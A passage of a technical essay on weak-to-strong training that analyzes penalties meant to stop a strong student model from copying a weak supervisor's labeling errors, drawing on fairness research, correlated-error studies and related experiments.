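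The problem also occurs in small tabular datasets. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, trained neural networks on criminal records to predict reoffending and compared the fairness gap on training and test data. The test gap was larger with every method, especially when there were few training examples. Some fairness penalties doubled the difference between the two gaps compared with ordinary training, but the test gap can still shrink when this happens. For example, if a penalty lowers the training gap from 10 points to 1 and the test gap from 12 to 5, the difference doubles from 2 to 4 while the test gap falls by more than half.

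Laakom and colleagues also derive a bound for equalized odds. In one simple form, the difference between training and test gaps, with the two classes added together, is at most about

√(2nI) / (m + 2),

where n is the number of examples, m is the size of the smallest cell, and I is the mutual information between the network's weights and those examples, measured with natural logarithms. With 400 gold snippets and 40 in the smallest cell, this guarantees a difference below 10 points only if the weights contain less than about 0.03 bits about the gold set. A student that had memorized all 400 true labels would hold about 289 bits beyond what the weak labels give. The bound is loose in this form, though the paper's refined versions came close to the measured differences.

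Based on the same analysis, Laakom and colleagues tried giving each protected group half of every training batch, but they tested this only for demographic parity. With 2,500 training examples, it cut one method's test gap between men and women from 2.6 points to 0.3. With 250 examples, the gap fell only from 5.6 points to 4.2. A gold set of 400 examples is closer in size to the smaller training set.

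### A constraint in training and a correction afterwards

Woodworth and colleagues prove two theorems about this problem. They consider a learner that picks the most accurate classifier from some class, subject to a limit on its measured equalized-odds gap. Their upper bound on the true gap grows with the complexity of the class. Theorem 2 shows that this is a real effect and not a weakness of the proof. For some class of |H| classifiers and some distribution of data, the learned classifier has, with probability at least one half, a true gap of at least

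3 ln((|H| − 1)/5) / (4 n P_min),

where P_min is the probability of the smallest cell. With 400 examples and a smallest cell of 10%, this formula gives 10 points for a thousand classifiers, 23 for a million and 36 for a billion. These are worst cases, since the theorem allows the class and the data to be chosen to make the constraint fail. But a language model with billions of adjustable weights can represent far more than a billion classifiers.

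Theorem 1 avoids this growth by adding a second step. The learner trains on half of the examples, then uses the held-out half to fit a correction. The correction consists of four probabilities that the final answer is "yes", one for each combination of the classifier's answer and the protected attribute. Because the second step fits only these four numbers, the bound on the final gap doesn't depend on the complexity of the class, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n P_min). The accuracy guarantee still depends on complexity.

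For weak-to-strong training, the correction has a serious drawback, because it equalizes error rates by adding errors. The leaning student from earlier is right on 95% of the snippets that the supervisor got right and on 60% of the rest. The best correction keeps the student's answer when it disagrees with the supervisor and reverses a random 26% of its answers when the two agree. The student is then right on 70% of the snippets in both groups, which satisfies equalized odds, but its overall accuracy falls from 88% to 70%. Equal error rates may be worth some loss of accuracy in lending, but accuracy is the whole purpose of weak-to-strong training.

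The correction lowers accuracy less if training has already removed most of the gap. A student that is right on 90% and 85% of the two groups loses about 3 points. Woodworth and colleagues prove that an exact correction never lowers accuracy by more than the gap it removes, which is why they constrain the training first. Even so, a correction that makes the student less accurate is useful only to someone who needs equalized odds for its own sake.

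The correction also needs the weak label for every new input. Running the supervisor takes little compute if it is a small language model, but if it is a person, someone has to label every new snippet. *OxonFair* (2024), a paper on a fairness toolkit, points to a method that infers the protected group from the input and compresses the group-specific rules into a single network. The counterpart here would be a network that predicts the supervisor's label from the code, and the correction would depend on how accurate those predictions were.

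*OxonFair* chooses its decision thresholds on held-out data, because constraints enforced on the training set don't generalize once the model has overfitted it. The paper reports that decision trees, random forests and boosted trees with default settings also reached zero training error on standard tabular datasets, and that a widely used method of constrained training then failed to enforce fairness.

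### Dividing the gold set

One remedy is to fit the adversary on one part of the gold set and penalize the student on another. If the student stops copying the supervisor only on the snippets in the second part, its answers on the first part still follow the supervisor, and the adversary detects this.

However, the adversary then has no way to learn what the student does on the second part. Suppose the adversary has learned to predict weak labels from the leaning student's answers. Its loss on the second part is 0.74 bits if the student answers truthfully there, and 1.84 bits if the student gives the opposite of every weak label. The objective rewards a higher adversary loss, so a student that can memorize this part does best by always contradicting the supervisor, which makes it wrong on 80% of these snippets. With a single shared gold set, the adversary would soon learn to infer W from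 the contradictions, because an answer that is always the opposite of W reveals W completely.

An adversary loss far above 0.72 bits on the penalized part is a warning sign, because predicting the supervisor's usual label frequencies would give a lower loss. Swapping the two parts every few steps would let the adversary detect the contradictions, but the student would be penalized on all 400 snippets and could memorize them all.

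A third part of the gold set, used only for testing, can reveal memorization but doesn't prevent it. With an equal split, this part contains about 13 supervisor errors per class, which is too few to measure a moderate gap but enough to catch a student that has memorized the other gold snippets as exceptions and copies the supervisor everywhere else. Such a student's gap on the test part would be close to 100 points. The student also should not train on the weak labels of the test snippets. Otherwise it may memorize those labels one by one, and the test would then show copying that doesn't extend to new code.

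### Making memorization harder

Veldanda and colleagues tried several ways to keep their large networks from fitting the training data perfectly. Weight decay keeps the weights small, and early stopping ends training when the validation loss starts to rise. Flooding sets a floor for the main training loss and reverses the gradient whenever the loss drops below it. To compare the methods, they chose separate decision thresholds for men and women so that the gap was at most 10 points, then measured the remaining error. These are the results for the widest network on the hair-color task.

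| Training | Test error with the gap held to 10 points |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 5.76% |
| Penalty | 6.07% |
| Penalty and weak weight decay | 5.08% |
| Penalty and strong weight decay | 6.57% |
| Penalty and early stopping | 4.70% |
| Penalty and flooding | 4.67% |

The table has no row for early stopping without a penalty, so part of the gain may come from early stopping alone. But the penalty seems to contribute too, because the error with early stopping fell from 5.45% to 4.70% as the penalty's weight tripled. Flooding, the best method here, gave only small improvements on the bird images.

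Both of the best methods need changes before they suit weak labels. Early stopping worked much better when it was based on the main validation loss than on the total loss including the penalty (4.70% against 6.80%). The main loss in that experiment compared answers with the truth. In weak-to-strong training it compares them with the supervisor's labels, so it can keep falling while the student gets better at predicting the supervisor's errors. The decision to stop would have to rely on held-out gold labels, as it did in Burns and colleagues' 2023 experiments.

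In the running example, a natural floor for flooding is 0.722 bits, the loss of a truthful student on the weak labels. Estimating this floor requires only the supervisor's error rates, and it applies to all 10,000 snippets, so it rules out the student in the first table that reaches 0.029 bits by making exceptions. But a student that always favors the supervisor's label and gives it a probability of only 61% also has a loss of 0.722 bits, so the floor limits the student's confidence without preventing it from copying the supervisor's answers.

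Another approach is to train only a few parameters, for example a single linear layer on top of a frozen network. In the bird experiment, the researchers froze a pretrained network, mapped its output to between 10 and 10,000 random features, and trained only a linear classifier on them. The penalty worked while the classifier had too few features to fit its 4,795 training images perfectly, and it stopped working above about 400 features.

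The limit may have to be much lower for a gold set of 400. A linear classifier with 400 features can generally fit any labeling of 400 examples, and the hidden layers of large language models have thousands of features. A student that already copies the supervisor needs to change only about 80 of its gold answers to match the gold labels. But a layer with a few dozen features may be too simple to separate correct code from incorrect code that the supervisor would pass. Restricting the trainable parameters therefore helps only if the frozen network already represents correctness in a simple form.

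### Invented true labels

If memorizing 400 snippets is the problem, we could apply the penalty to all 10,000 by inventing true labels for the rest. But two obvious sources give a penalty of zero for every student. If the invented label is the student's own output, the penalty is

I(f;W|f) = H(W|f) − H(W|f,f) = 0,

and if it is the weak label, the penalty is I(f;W|W), which is zero as well. If the label is the student's yes-or-no answer and f is its probability, the penalty can be positive, but it responds only to differences in confidence among snippets that got the same answer. A student that copied every weak label with the same confidence would have no penalty.

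So the labels have to come from a third source, such as another model or a set of automatic tests. Suppose this source's label, Z, is right 90% of the time in each class and its errors are unrelated to the supervisor's. The penalty on the unlabeled inputs is then I(f;W|Z).

| Student | Accuracy | Loss on W (bits) | Penalty given Z (bits) | Total at weight 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the supervisor | 80% | 0 | 0.827 | 1.653 |
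| Truthful | 100% | 0.722 | 0.105 | 0.932 |
| Copies the third source | 90% | 0.827 | 0 | 0.827 |

The truthful student is penalized because Z doesn't fully determine Y, so a correct answer gives information about W even when Z is known. The student that copies the third source has the lowest total, by the earlier argument about the conditional penalty with Z in place of Y. A real student would end up copying that source only if the errors in Z follow a pattern it can learn. If the errors are random, the student can't predict them, and the truth remains its best guess.

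The third source must also make its errors on different snippets from the supervisor. If both wrongly reject long code, Z agrees with W on those snippets, and the student isn't penalized for copying the errors. The gold set is better used to measure how often the two sources are wrong together than to check only the accuracy of Z.

In fairness research, labels that depend on the classifier have given poor results. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Constraints in Semi-supervised Learning*, trained simple classifiers on labeled and unlabeled records. They gave each unlabeled record a label based on similar records and the classifier's current predictions, and updated these labels during training. They applied a fairness constraint to either the labeled or the unlabeled records. The table shows the difference in overall error rate between two groups under the strictest constraint.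 This difference is a looser measure than equalized odds.

| Constraint applied to | Bank customers: gap | Bank customers: accuracy | Titanic passengers: gap | Titanic passengers: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled records | 9.1 points | 86.4% | 2.9 points | 74.5% |
| Unlabeled records | 18.5 points | 84.1% | 40.0 points | 71.4% |
| Both, pooled | 9.9 points | 86.1% | 1.8 points | 74.8% |

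The constraint on invented labels was far worse on both datasets, even though the unlabeled records came from the same source as the labeled ones. The paper attributes this to the invented labels entering the constraint and changing during training. Including the unlabeled records generally helped with demographic parity, which doesn't use true labels, and this suggests that the problem was the invented labels rather than the extra records. The Titanic test sets had only about 200 passengers, but the results are averages over ten random splits and the difference is very large.

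Noroozi, Mojab and colleagues (2019) report a more encouraging result in *Leveraging Semi-Supervised Learning for Fairness using Neural Networks*. They trained a small network on census records and kept the true labels of only 100, 200 or 300 people out of more than 31,000. For the others, they used the network's own predictions as training targets whenever it was at least 99% confident. At the same level of equalized odds on test data, this network was more accurate than one trained only on the labeled records. The advantage was largest with the fewest labels.

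The invented labels probably didn't improve the fairness term, because the paper defines the equalized-odds term as an average over only the records with a known true label. The other records affected only the main loss. The experiment is therefore fairly close to the training loop for weak labels, where the main loss uses every example and the penalty uses a few hundred. It shows that this arrangement can work on new data in a network with one hidden layer of 32 units that was regularized and tuned on validation data. Noroozi and colleagues also tested how the amount of unlabeled data affects fairness, but only for demographic parity.

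### When only some inputs can be checked

So far the gold set has been a random sample. In practice, people can often determine the truth only for easier inputs, such as functions short enough to test thoroughly. If the supervisor makes no mistakes on those inputs, then W = Y throughout the gold set. The penalty can't exceed H(W|Y), which is zero there, so the adversary learns nothing and every student's penalty is zero.

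The supervisor may instead make different mistakes on the inputs that nobody can check. Suppose half of the 10,000 snippets are short, and the supervisor is wrong on 10% of them because it is biased against unusual formatting. The other half are long, and it is wrong on 30% of them because it is biased against length. Overall it is still right 80% of the time. If the gold set contains only short snippets, the penalty discourages the student from relying on formatting but doesn't affect its use of length.

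A student that is truthful on short code but copies the supervisor on long code receives no penalty. It is 85% accurate and agrees with 95% of the weak labels, while a student that is truthful on all code agrees with only 80%. Training on the weak labels therefore favors the selective copier, whose loss on them is 0.23 bits, compared with 0.68 for the truthful student.

The student can fail this way without memorizing anything, because it only has to tell short code from long code, which is easy. Early stopping and small trainable layers therefore offer little protection, and verifying ten times as many short snippets would not change the result. A held-out test set of short snippets would also show a gap of zero, so in the running example, the selective copier would appear completely successful until someone checked its answers on long code.

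### Equalized odds under distribution shift

Fairness researchers have asked when a classifier that satisfies equalized odds on one set of data, the source, will also satisfy it on another, the target. Here the gold set is the source and the inputs whose truth is unknown are the target. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (2019) notes that enforcing a fairness constraint on the source doesn't guarantee fairness on the target. Two results in *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (2022) identify cases where fairness does carry over.

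In the first case, only the frequency of the protected attribute changes. Here, that means the supervisor errs more often on the target, but the snippets within each cell are of the same kind. Equalized odds still holds, because it compares rates within cells and ignores the cells' sizes. So a gold set with too few supervisor errors can still lead to the right student, if those errors are typical.

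In the second case, the frequency of some other factor, such as code length, changes, and equalized odds already holds separately at every length. Holding on average isn't enough. Suppose the student has a 20-point gap in favor of copying on long code and an equal gap in the opposite direction on short code. An even mixture shows no gap, but a target with 80% long code has a 12-point gap. This result doesn't help when the gold set contains only short code, because nobody can check whether the condition holds on long code.

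*Transfer of Machine Learning Fairness across Domains* (2019) gives a bound for more general changes. Leaving out terms for sampling error and for how well any one model can fit both datasets, it has the form

gap on target ≤ gap on source + ½(d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄).

Each combination of true label and protected attribute has its own distance d, which measures how easily classifiers of the given kind can tell source examples with that combination from target examples with the same one. All four distances must be small. If the source is short code and the target is long code, a classifier that uses length can separate them perfectly, so each distance takes its maximum value of 2 and the bound allows a gap of any size. Computing the distances also requires sorting the target examples by true label, which we can't do for the unlabeled inputs.

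Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, derive bounds for two kinds of change, one in the distribution of inputs and one in the frequencies of the true labels. They report that the bounds can be estimated in practice, even when their assumptions hold only approximately. But the bounds require a limit on how far the target differs from the source, and the gold set can't provide that limit for inputs that had no chance of entering it.

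A few expert labels can replace much of this theory. Suppose experts spend several days on each of 50 long snippets. The supervisor will be wrong on about 15 of them. The selective copier will copy all of these errors, while a truthful student will answer correctly, so even this small sample is enough to distinguish the two. If experts can't determine the truth for long code even with days of work, neither the penalty nor a test on short code can distinguish these students.

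## When a student shares the supervisor's errors without copying them

A student can have an equalized-odds gap without copying its supervisor, because some examples are harder than others and both may get those wrong. Two people who sit the same exam in separate rooms tend to miss the same questions for the same reason.

### Hard inputs are enough to produce a gap

Suppose half of the snippets are easy, and the student and supervisor both judge all of those correctly. On the hard half, each model is right 60% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Each model is then 80% accurate overall. All of the supervisor's errors are on hard snippets, where the student errs 40% of the time. Of the snippets that the supervisor got right, three-eighths are hard, so the student errs on 3/8 × 40% = 15% of them. The student's error rate is therefore 25 points higher on snippets the supervisor got wrong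 than on those it got right, even if the student was never trained on a weak label.

With 400 gold labels, the standard error of this gap is about 8 points, so the gold set would usually be enough to detect it. More labels would only make the false evidence of copying look stronger.

Engineers met this problem when they tried to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote on the outputs. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) define θ(x) as the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. The probability that two versions both fail exceeds the product of their failure rates by the variance of θ over the inputs, so versions fail independently only if every input is equally hard. In the example, θ is 0 on half of the snippets and 0.4 on the rest. Its variance is therefore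 0.04, and both models are wrong on 8% of the snippets instead of the 4% expected under independence. By 2001, when Littlewood, Popov and Strigini published their review *Modelling software design diversity*, researchers had shown that engineers could not assume independent failures.

A student and its supervisor may have trouble with different inputs, in which case a covariance replaces the variance. If neither model copies and their errors on any given input are unrelated, then within each class

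gap = Cov(θ_student, θ_supervisor) / (e(1 − e)),

where e is the supervisor's error rate. In the example this is 0.04/0.16 = 0.25. The gap is smaller if the two models struggle with different snippets, and negative if the student does worse where the supervisor does better.

### How the penalty can add errors

The student can close the gap by learning to judge the hard snippets, which is what we want. If it has reached the limit of its ability, it can instead close the gap by getting easy snippets wrong. The supervisor got all of those right, so new errors there raise the student's error rate in the group where it was lower. The gap reaches zero when the student also errs on 40% of the easy snippets, which brings its overall accuracy down to 60%.

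The table shows when this pays. As before, each loss assumes the best possible probabilities for the student's outputs.

| Student | Accuracy | Gap | Loss on W (bits) | Penalty (bits) | Total at weight 2 | Total at weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More confident on easy snippets | 80% | 25 points | 0.499 | 0.236 | 0.972 | 1.682 |
| Same answers, equal confidence on all | 80% | 25 points | 0.795 | 0.040 | 0.875 | 0.994 |
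| Also errs on 20% of easy snippets | 70% | 12.5 points | 0.925 | 0.008 | 0.941 | 0.966 |
| Also errs on 40% of easy snippets | 60% | 0 | 0.990 | 0 | 0.990 | 0.990 |

The penalty first makes the student's confidence less useful. High confidence marks a snippet as easy, which lets the adversary predict that the supervisor was right, so at a weight of 2 the student does better on its training objective by hiding which snippets are easy. Above a weight of about 3.3, it does better still by also getting some easy snippets wrong. The schedule that Zhang and colleagues used passes a weight of 5 after 25 steps, and in their census experiment false positives among women rose as the gap closed.

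### A large gap without weak labels

Goel and colleagues measure the similarity of two models by how often both are right or both are wrong, compared with what their accuracies predict. If a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies, independent models would match in this way on a share c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) of the inputs. The similarity is

(c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is the observed share. The full measure also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. In the worked example c_obs is 0.76 and c_exp is 0.68, so the similarity is 0.25. The measure corrects for accuracy but not for difficulty.

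Goel and colleagues found in their weak-to-strong experiment that students gained less when they were more similar to their supervisors, but they say they have not established causation. Similarity depended mostly on the task and varied little between pairs of models on the same task, as one would expect if differences between tasks caused much of this relationship.

The averages also allow a more direct check. The ceiling models were trained only on true labels, so they could not have copied the supervisor's errors. On average, the supervisor was right on 79.2% of the test questions, the ceiling model on 86.3%, and at least one of them on 89.2%. From these three figures we can calculate how often both were right, only the supervisor was, only the ceiling model was, and neither was.

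| | Ceiling model right | Ceiling model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right | 76.3% | 2.9% |
| Supervisor wrong | 10.0% | 10.8% |

The ceiling model was wrong on 52% of the questions the supervisor got wrong and on 4% of the other questions. These rates pool the two classes, and the 48-point gap between them arose without any copying. If both classes behave alike, the conditional penalty on the ceiling model's answers would be about 0.19 bits.

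The same calculation for the weakly trained student gives error rates of about 59% and 5%, a gap of about 54 points. This figure could be off by several points because the published averages don't combine exactly. Even so, most of the student's gap would probably exist without the weak labels. A penalty on the whole gap would mainly act on errors that a student trained on the true labels also makes.

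Difficulty explains only part of the 48-point gap. The supervisor and the ceiling model were fine-tuned on the same examples, which may have made their errors more alike. If a benchmark's answer is wrong, two models that both answer correctly are both marked wrong. The averages also pool 15 tasks, and models of all sizes do worse on the harder tasks, so a gold set for a single task would probably show a smaller gap.

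### Shared difficulty or shared training data

Two models may miss the same question because it is hard, but its difficulty doesn't explain why they choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong. Across 349 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Across 71 models on another, the figures were 60% and 33%.

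Some of this agreement must come from wrong options that would tempt anyone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. It attributes this to shared misconceptions, often encouraged by an attractive wrong option. But tempting options don't explain why related models agree more. In Kim and colleagues' larger dataset, a shared developer added about 7 points to the agreement rate, and a shared base architecture added about 8. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different developers.

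Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, account for tempting wrong answers. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question draws models to the same wrong answer. They also compared the models' writing on unrelated prompts, using a measure based on how well a compression program exploits patterns the texts share. Average excess agreement was 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 among those with the least similar. Their baseline uses each model's overall error rate, so the excess still includes agreement that arises because some questions are harder than others. By my calculation, the two models in the worked example would score 0.16 even if they had nothing in common except which questions they found hard. The difference between similar and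 dissimilar pairs is better evidence of a cause in the models themselves, because all pairs answered the same questions.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested the role of difficulty most directly in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They reanalyzed the two leaderboards using a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct response depends on the test taker's ability and the item's difficulty. When they let difficulty vary between items, the excess correlations between models shrank substantially, and some became slightly negative.

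That result can be read in two ways, because the difficulties were estimated from the same models' answers. If all the models share a misconception, the question looks hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this by training 40 random forests, which are classifiers built from decision trees, to predict income. The forests looked almost independent when analyzed alone. Their correlation appeared only after the researchers added other kinds of classifier, which disagreed with the forests and so gave a more general estimate of difficulty. On the more varied leaderboard, a second dimension of ability separated the language models into two clusters. The clusters matched the models' origins better than the types of question, and Jo and colleagues conclude that some real dependence remains there.

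Studies disagree about whether models from the same family share more errors. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026), the shared error structure that a single scale of ability and difficulty doesn't explain depends on closely related models in the Phi and Llama families. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on estimating unknown quantities and found that errors were not distinguishably more correlated within families than between them. The models' average errors on each question had a correlation of about 0.65 by robust measures and tended to be in the same direction, which difficulty alone wouldn't produce. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the result little. Properties of the questions and similar training text remain possible causes.

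None of these studies trained language models on separate bodies of text, which would be the obvious way to tell the causes apart. The evidence suggests that difficulty accounts for many shared errors and that related models share some beyond that. The additional overlap matters for weak-to-strong training because the supervisor is often a smaller model from the student's own family. Errors from shared pretraining are still worth correcting, but the student didn't learn them from the weak labels.

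### Conditioning on difficulty

One fix is to give the adversary a difficulty rating D along with the true label, so that the penalty becomes I(f;W|Y,D). In the worked example, the student errs on 40% of the hard snippets whether or not the supervisor was right, so the gap among them is zero. No gap can be computed for the easy snippets because the supervisor makes no errors on them.

With two levels of difficulty, there are eight cells instead of four. The standard error rises only from 8 to 10 points here because all of the supervisor's errors are in the hard half. If the errors were spread evenly over five levels, each level would have only eight errors per class. Averaging the gaps over the levels would recover most of the precision, but gaps in opposite directions could then cancel out.

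This repair assumes that the rating is unrelated to the supervisor's bias. Suppose the rating is code length and the supervisor rejects every long snippet. Among long snippets W is always "faulty", so the student's output can't add any information about W. The penalty, which was meant to detect copying of the supervisor's errors, is therefore zero even for a student that copies all of these.

Jo and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any pattern of right and wrong answers, the questions can be sorted into types within which the models are independent. With two models, four types always suffice (both right, both wrong, only the first right, and only the second right). Conditioning on fine enough types can therefore hide any amount of copying.

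Rating a snippet's difficulty by how many other models miss it carries the same risk, since those models may share the supervisor's misconceptions. Li and Cai show that disagreements among supervisors don't reveal the error they all share. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026), a study of multilingual models, adjusts for difficulty using the models' own results and warns that this removes part of the signal being tested. A rating from outside the models, such as the time an expert needed to judge the snippet, is safer, as long as it doesn't correlate with the supervisor's bias.

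### Subtracting a comparison student's gap

Another repair doesn't require a difficulty rating. We train a copy of the student without any weak labels, for example on some of the gold set, and use its gap on other gold snippets as a baseline. We then penalize the real student only for the part of its gap that exceeds the baseline. In the worked example, the baseline would also be 25 points, so the real student would receive no penalty. In the experiment by Goel and colleagues, the ceiling model could provide the baseline, and only about 6 of the 54 points would count toward the penalty.

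The comparison student is assumed to be as able as the real one and to struggle with the same inputs, but a few hundred labels may not be enough to train such a model. If it gets the easy snippets right but can only guess on the hard ones, its gap is 31 points. Suppose the real student is better and gets 80% of the hard snippets right. It could still get wrong 35% of the snippets that the supervisor got wrong, and only 10% of the hard snippets that the supervisor got right. Its gap would also be 31 points, so it would avoid the penalty despite clear signs of copying.

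The baseline is also noisy. For two students like the one in the worked example, measured on the same 400 gold snippets, the difference between their gaps has a standard error of about 11 points, so an excess of 6 points would be too small to distinguish from noise. And if the real student's gap is above the baseline, the student can still lower its penalty by adding errors on easy snippets.

### Penalizing only shared errors

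That incentive disappears if the penalty depends only on how often the student repeats the supervisor's errors. In the worked example, this rate is 40% no matter how many easy snippets the student gets wrong.

With two possible answers, however, the student can avoid repeating an error only by giving the true answer. The penalty therefore amounts to extra training on the true labels of the roughly 80 gold snippets that the supervisor got wrong. It no longer tests for independence, because a student that contradicted the supervisor on every snippet would have no penalty, despite being only 20% accurate. The repair works only if the loss on the weak labels prevents this and the student's learning from the 80 corrections carries over to other snippets. Hard snippets still contribute to the penalty, but they now train the student toward the true labels.

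When a task has more than two possible answers, the penalty can be limited to cases where the student and supervisor give the same wrong answer. If a faulty snippet has one of five types of fault, two models that err independently and evenly across the four wrong types will give the same wrong answer on a quarter of the snippets they both get wrong. Only agreement above that rate would suggest copying. The leaderboard results show that models don't spread their errors evenly, so the baseline rate would have to be measured on models that never saw the weak labels.

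### Copying that cancels out across topics

Shared difficulty can produce a gap without copying, and copying can also occur without an overall gap. Suppose half of the snippets handle dates and half handle network connections, and the supervisor is 80% accurate on each topic. On date code, the student repeats 20% of the supervisor's errors and makes no others. On network code, it errs on 20% of the snippets that the supervisor got right and on no others.

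| | Student's errors where supervisor wrong | Student's errors where supervisor right | Gap | Penalty within topic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date code | 20% | 0% | 20 points | 0.098 |
| Network code | 0% | 20% | −20 points | 0.057 |
| Both together | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 |

The last row gives the result for an adversary that receives only the student's yes-or-no answer and the true label. An adversary that also receives the topic gains 0.077 bits on average, so it detects both patterns. Conditioning on topic is the same operation as conditioning on difficulty. It can remove a gap that reflects only a mixture of inputs, and can also reveal gaps that the mixture hides.

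Splitting the data by topic leaves a smaller sample for each comparison. With two topics, the 400 gold labels include only about 20 supervisor errors per class in each topic. Keeping the original precision in every topic takes twice as many labels for two topics and ten times as many for ten. The spurious gain that an adversary finds by chance also grows, from an average of about 0.007 bits with two topics to roughly 0.07 with twenty, which is almost as large as the real gain in this example.

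It might seem better to give the adversary the whole input and let it find the relevant topics itself. But the student computes its output from that same input, so

I(f;W|Y,X) = 0

for every student. A sufficiently capable adversary would predict the weak label directly from the code and ignore the student's answer, leaving the student with no penalty. A less capable adversary could still find some regional copying, because it would need the student's answer as a shortcut. Its gain would then depend on its own limitations as well as on the student, and with 80 supervisor errors it could easily fit patterns that aren't there.

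A few broad topics are therefore more practical, and the unlabeled snippets can help choose them. In the example, the student agrees with the supervisor on 84% of the date code and 64% of the network code, while a truthful student would agree on 80% of each. The 10,000 weak labels are enough to measure these rates precisely. We can use the rates to decide where more true labels would be most informative, although we can't tell from them whether the student copies more on date code or the supervisor is more accurate there.

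## What has been tried, and what else the same true labels could buy

A brief search of preprints found no experiment that trains a student on weak labels against an adversary that receives the true label and predicts the weak one, but one may exist. Some experiments share part of this method. Others use a small set of true labels without an adversary, so the 400 true labels could be used in those ways instead of for the penalty.

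### The nearest experiments

Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, added a fairness penalty to the weak-to-strong training of language models. A model with 14 million parameters supervised one with 410 million, and the task was again to predict incomes above $50,000, here from census records. The penalty was the covariance between a model's output and a person's sex, which pushes toward demographic parity and doesn't use the true label. Without the penalty, the gap between men and women in predicted high incomes was about the same for the student as for the supervisor. Penalizing only the supervisor made both models fairer, but the student was no fairer than its supervisor. Penalizing both made the student fairer than its supervisor. The gap shrank by up to 3 points, or 60%, and accuracy fell by no more than 1.5%.

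So a penalty like this can work while a language model fine-tunes on weak labels. But there the attribute was the person's sex, which each record listed, and the student's training target was income. If we replace sex with the weak label, the attribute and the target become the same, and the penalty becomes the unconditional one, which counts truthful answers as copying.

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies supervisors whose errors follow a pattern. In one dataset, most water birds appear over water, so a supervisor trained on these images tends to judge the bird by its background. The paper varies the share of atypical images, such as a land bird over water, both in the supervisor's training data and in the images it then labels for the student. In theory, a student with enough weak labels always beats its supervisor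 if the two shares are equal, and its advantage tends to shrink as they move apart. Experiments on four image datasets matched the theory. When the supervisor had seen few or no atypical images, training the student on a balanced set reduced its advantage, probably because the supervisor mislabels atypical images and a balanced set contains more of them.

Their remedy retrains the student on the images it is most confident about, with the loss (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability that the student gives to the weak label. The gradient of this loss is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.7, a label with a probability of 5% counts about an eighth as much as one with a probability of 95%. Accuracy rose in 67 of 70 comparisons. The average relative gain was between 4% and 12%, depending on the dataset, and accuracy on the worst-affected group of bird images rose by 21%.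 The remedy needs no expert labels, so any method that uses a gold set should beat it. However, the experiments trained only a final layer on top of frozen image networks, which gives the student less capacity to copy its supervisor than fine-tuning a whole language model does.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried a longer list of remedies on language models, also without giving the student true labels. A model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised one with 8 billion. With plain training, the student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets where the models weren't already close to perfect. The team then changed the loss to reward confident answers, penalize uncertain ones, or skip examples the student was already confident about. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the weak label from the student's internal activations. In one test they dropped examples where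 the probe's prediction strongly contradicted the weak label, and in another they trained the student on the probe's predictions instead of the weak labels.

None of these methods consistently beat plain training. The reward for confidence came closest, with better results on 16 of the 21 datasets, but two significance tests gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079. Sixteen or more wins would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so the losses must have been fairly large compared with the wins. The team suggests that plain training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks, which would leave little for a penalty to recover. The experiment by Goel and colleagues, with models of similar size, shows a little more room for improvement, since their students still missed 28% of the supervisor's errors that the same model could learn to correct.

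Theory also gives reasons to doubt methods without true labels. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) analyzes label refinement, in which the strong model reads some weakly labeled examples and then writes new labels. Under the paper's assumptions, both refinement and plain weak training keep an error that no amount of weak data removes. The paper also constructs a procedure that does converge to the truth, but describes it as idealized and possibly impractical.

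### Training on the true labels directly

The simplest way to use a gold set is to train on it. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, fine-tuned a student on weak labels and then on a separate set of true ones. They assumed that a true label costs $1 and a weak label $0.10, and looked for the best mix at each budget. The table gives averages over three question-answering tasks, with a supervisor of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 8 billion.

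| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of weak labels in the best mix |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

At $257, the best mix is about 1,200 weak labels and 135 true ones. A smaller budget buys so few true labels that weak ones help more, while with a much larger one weak labels add nothing. At these prices the running example's labels would cost $1,400, close to the budget at which true labels alone do best, although two variants of the method reached the same 82% at $1,025 with 90% weak labels. These budgets exclude the 8,000 true labels used to train the supervisor.

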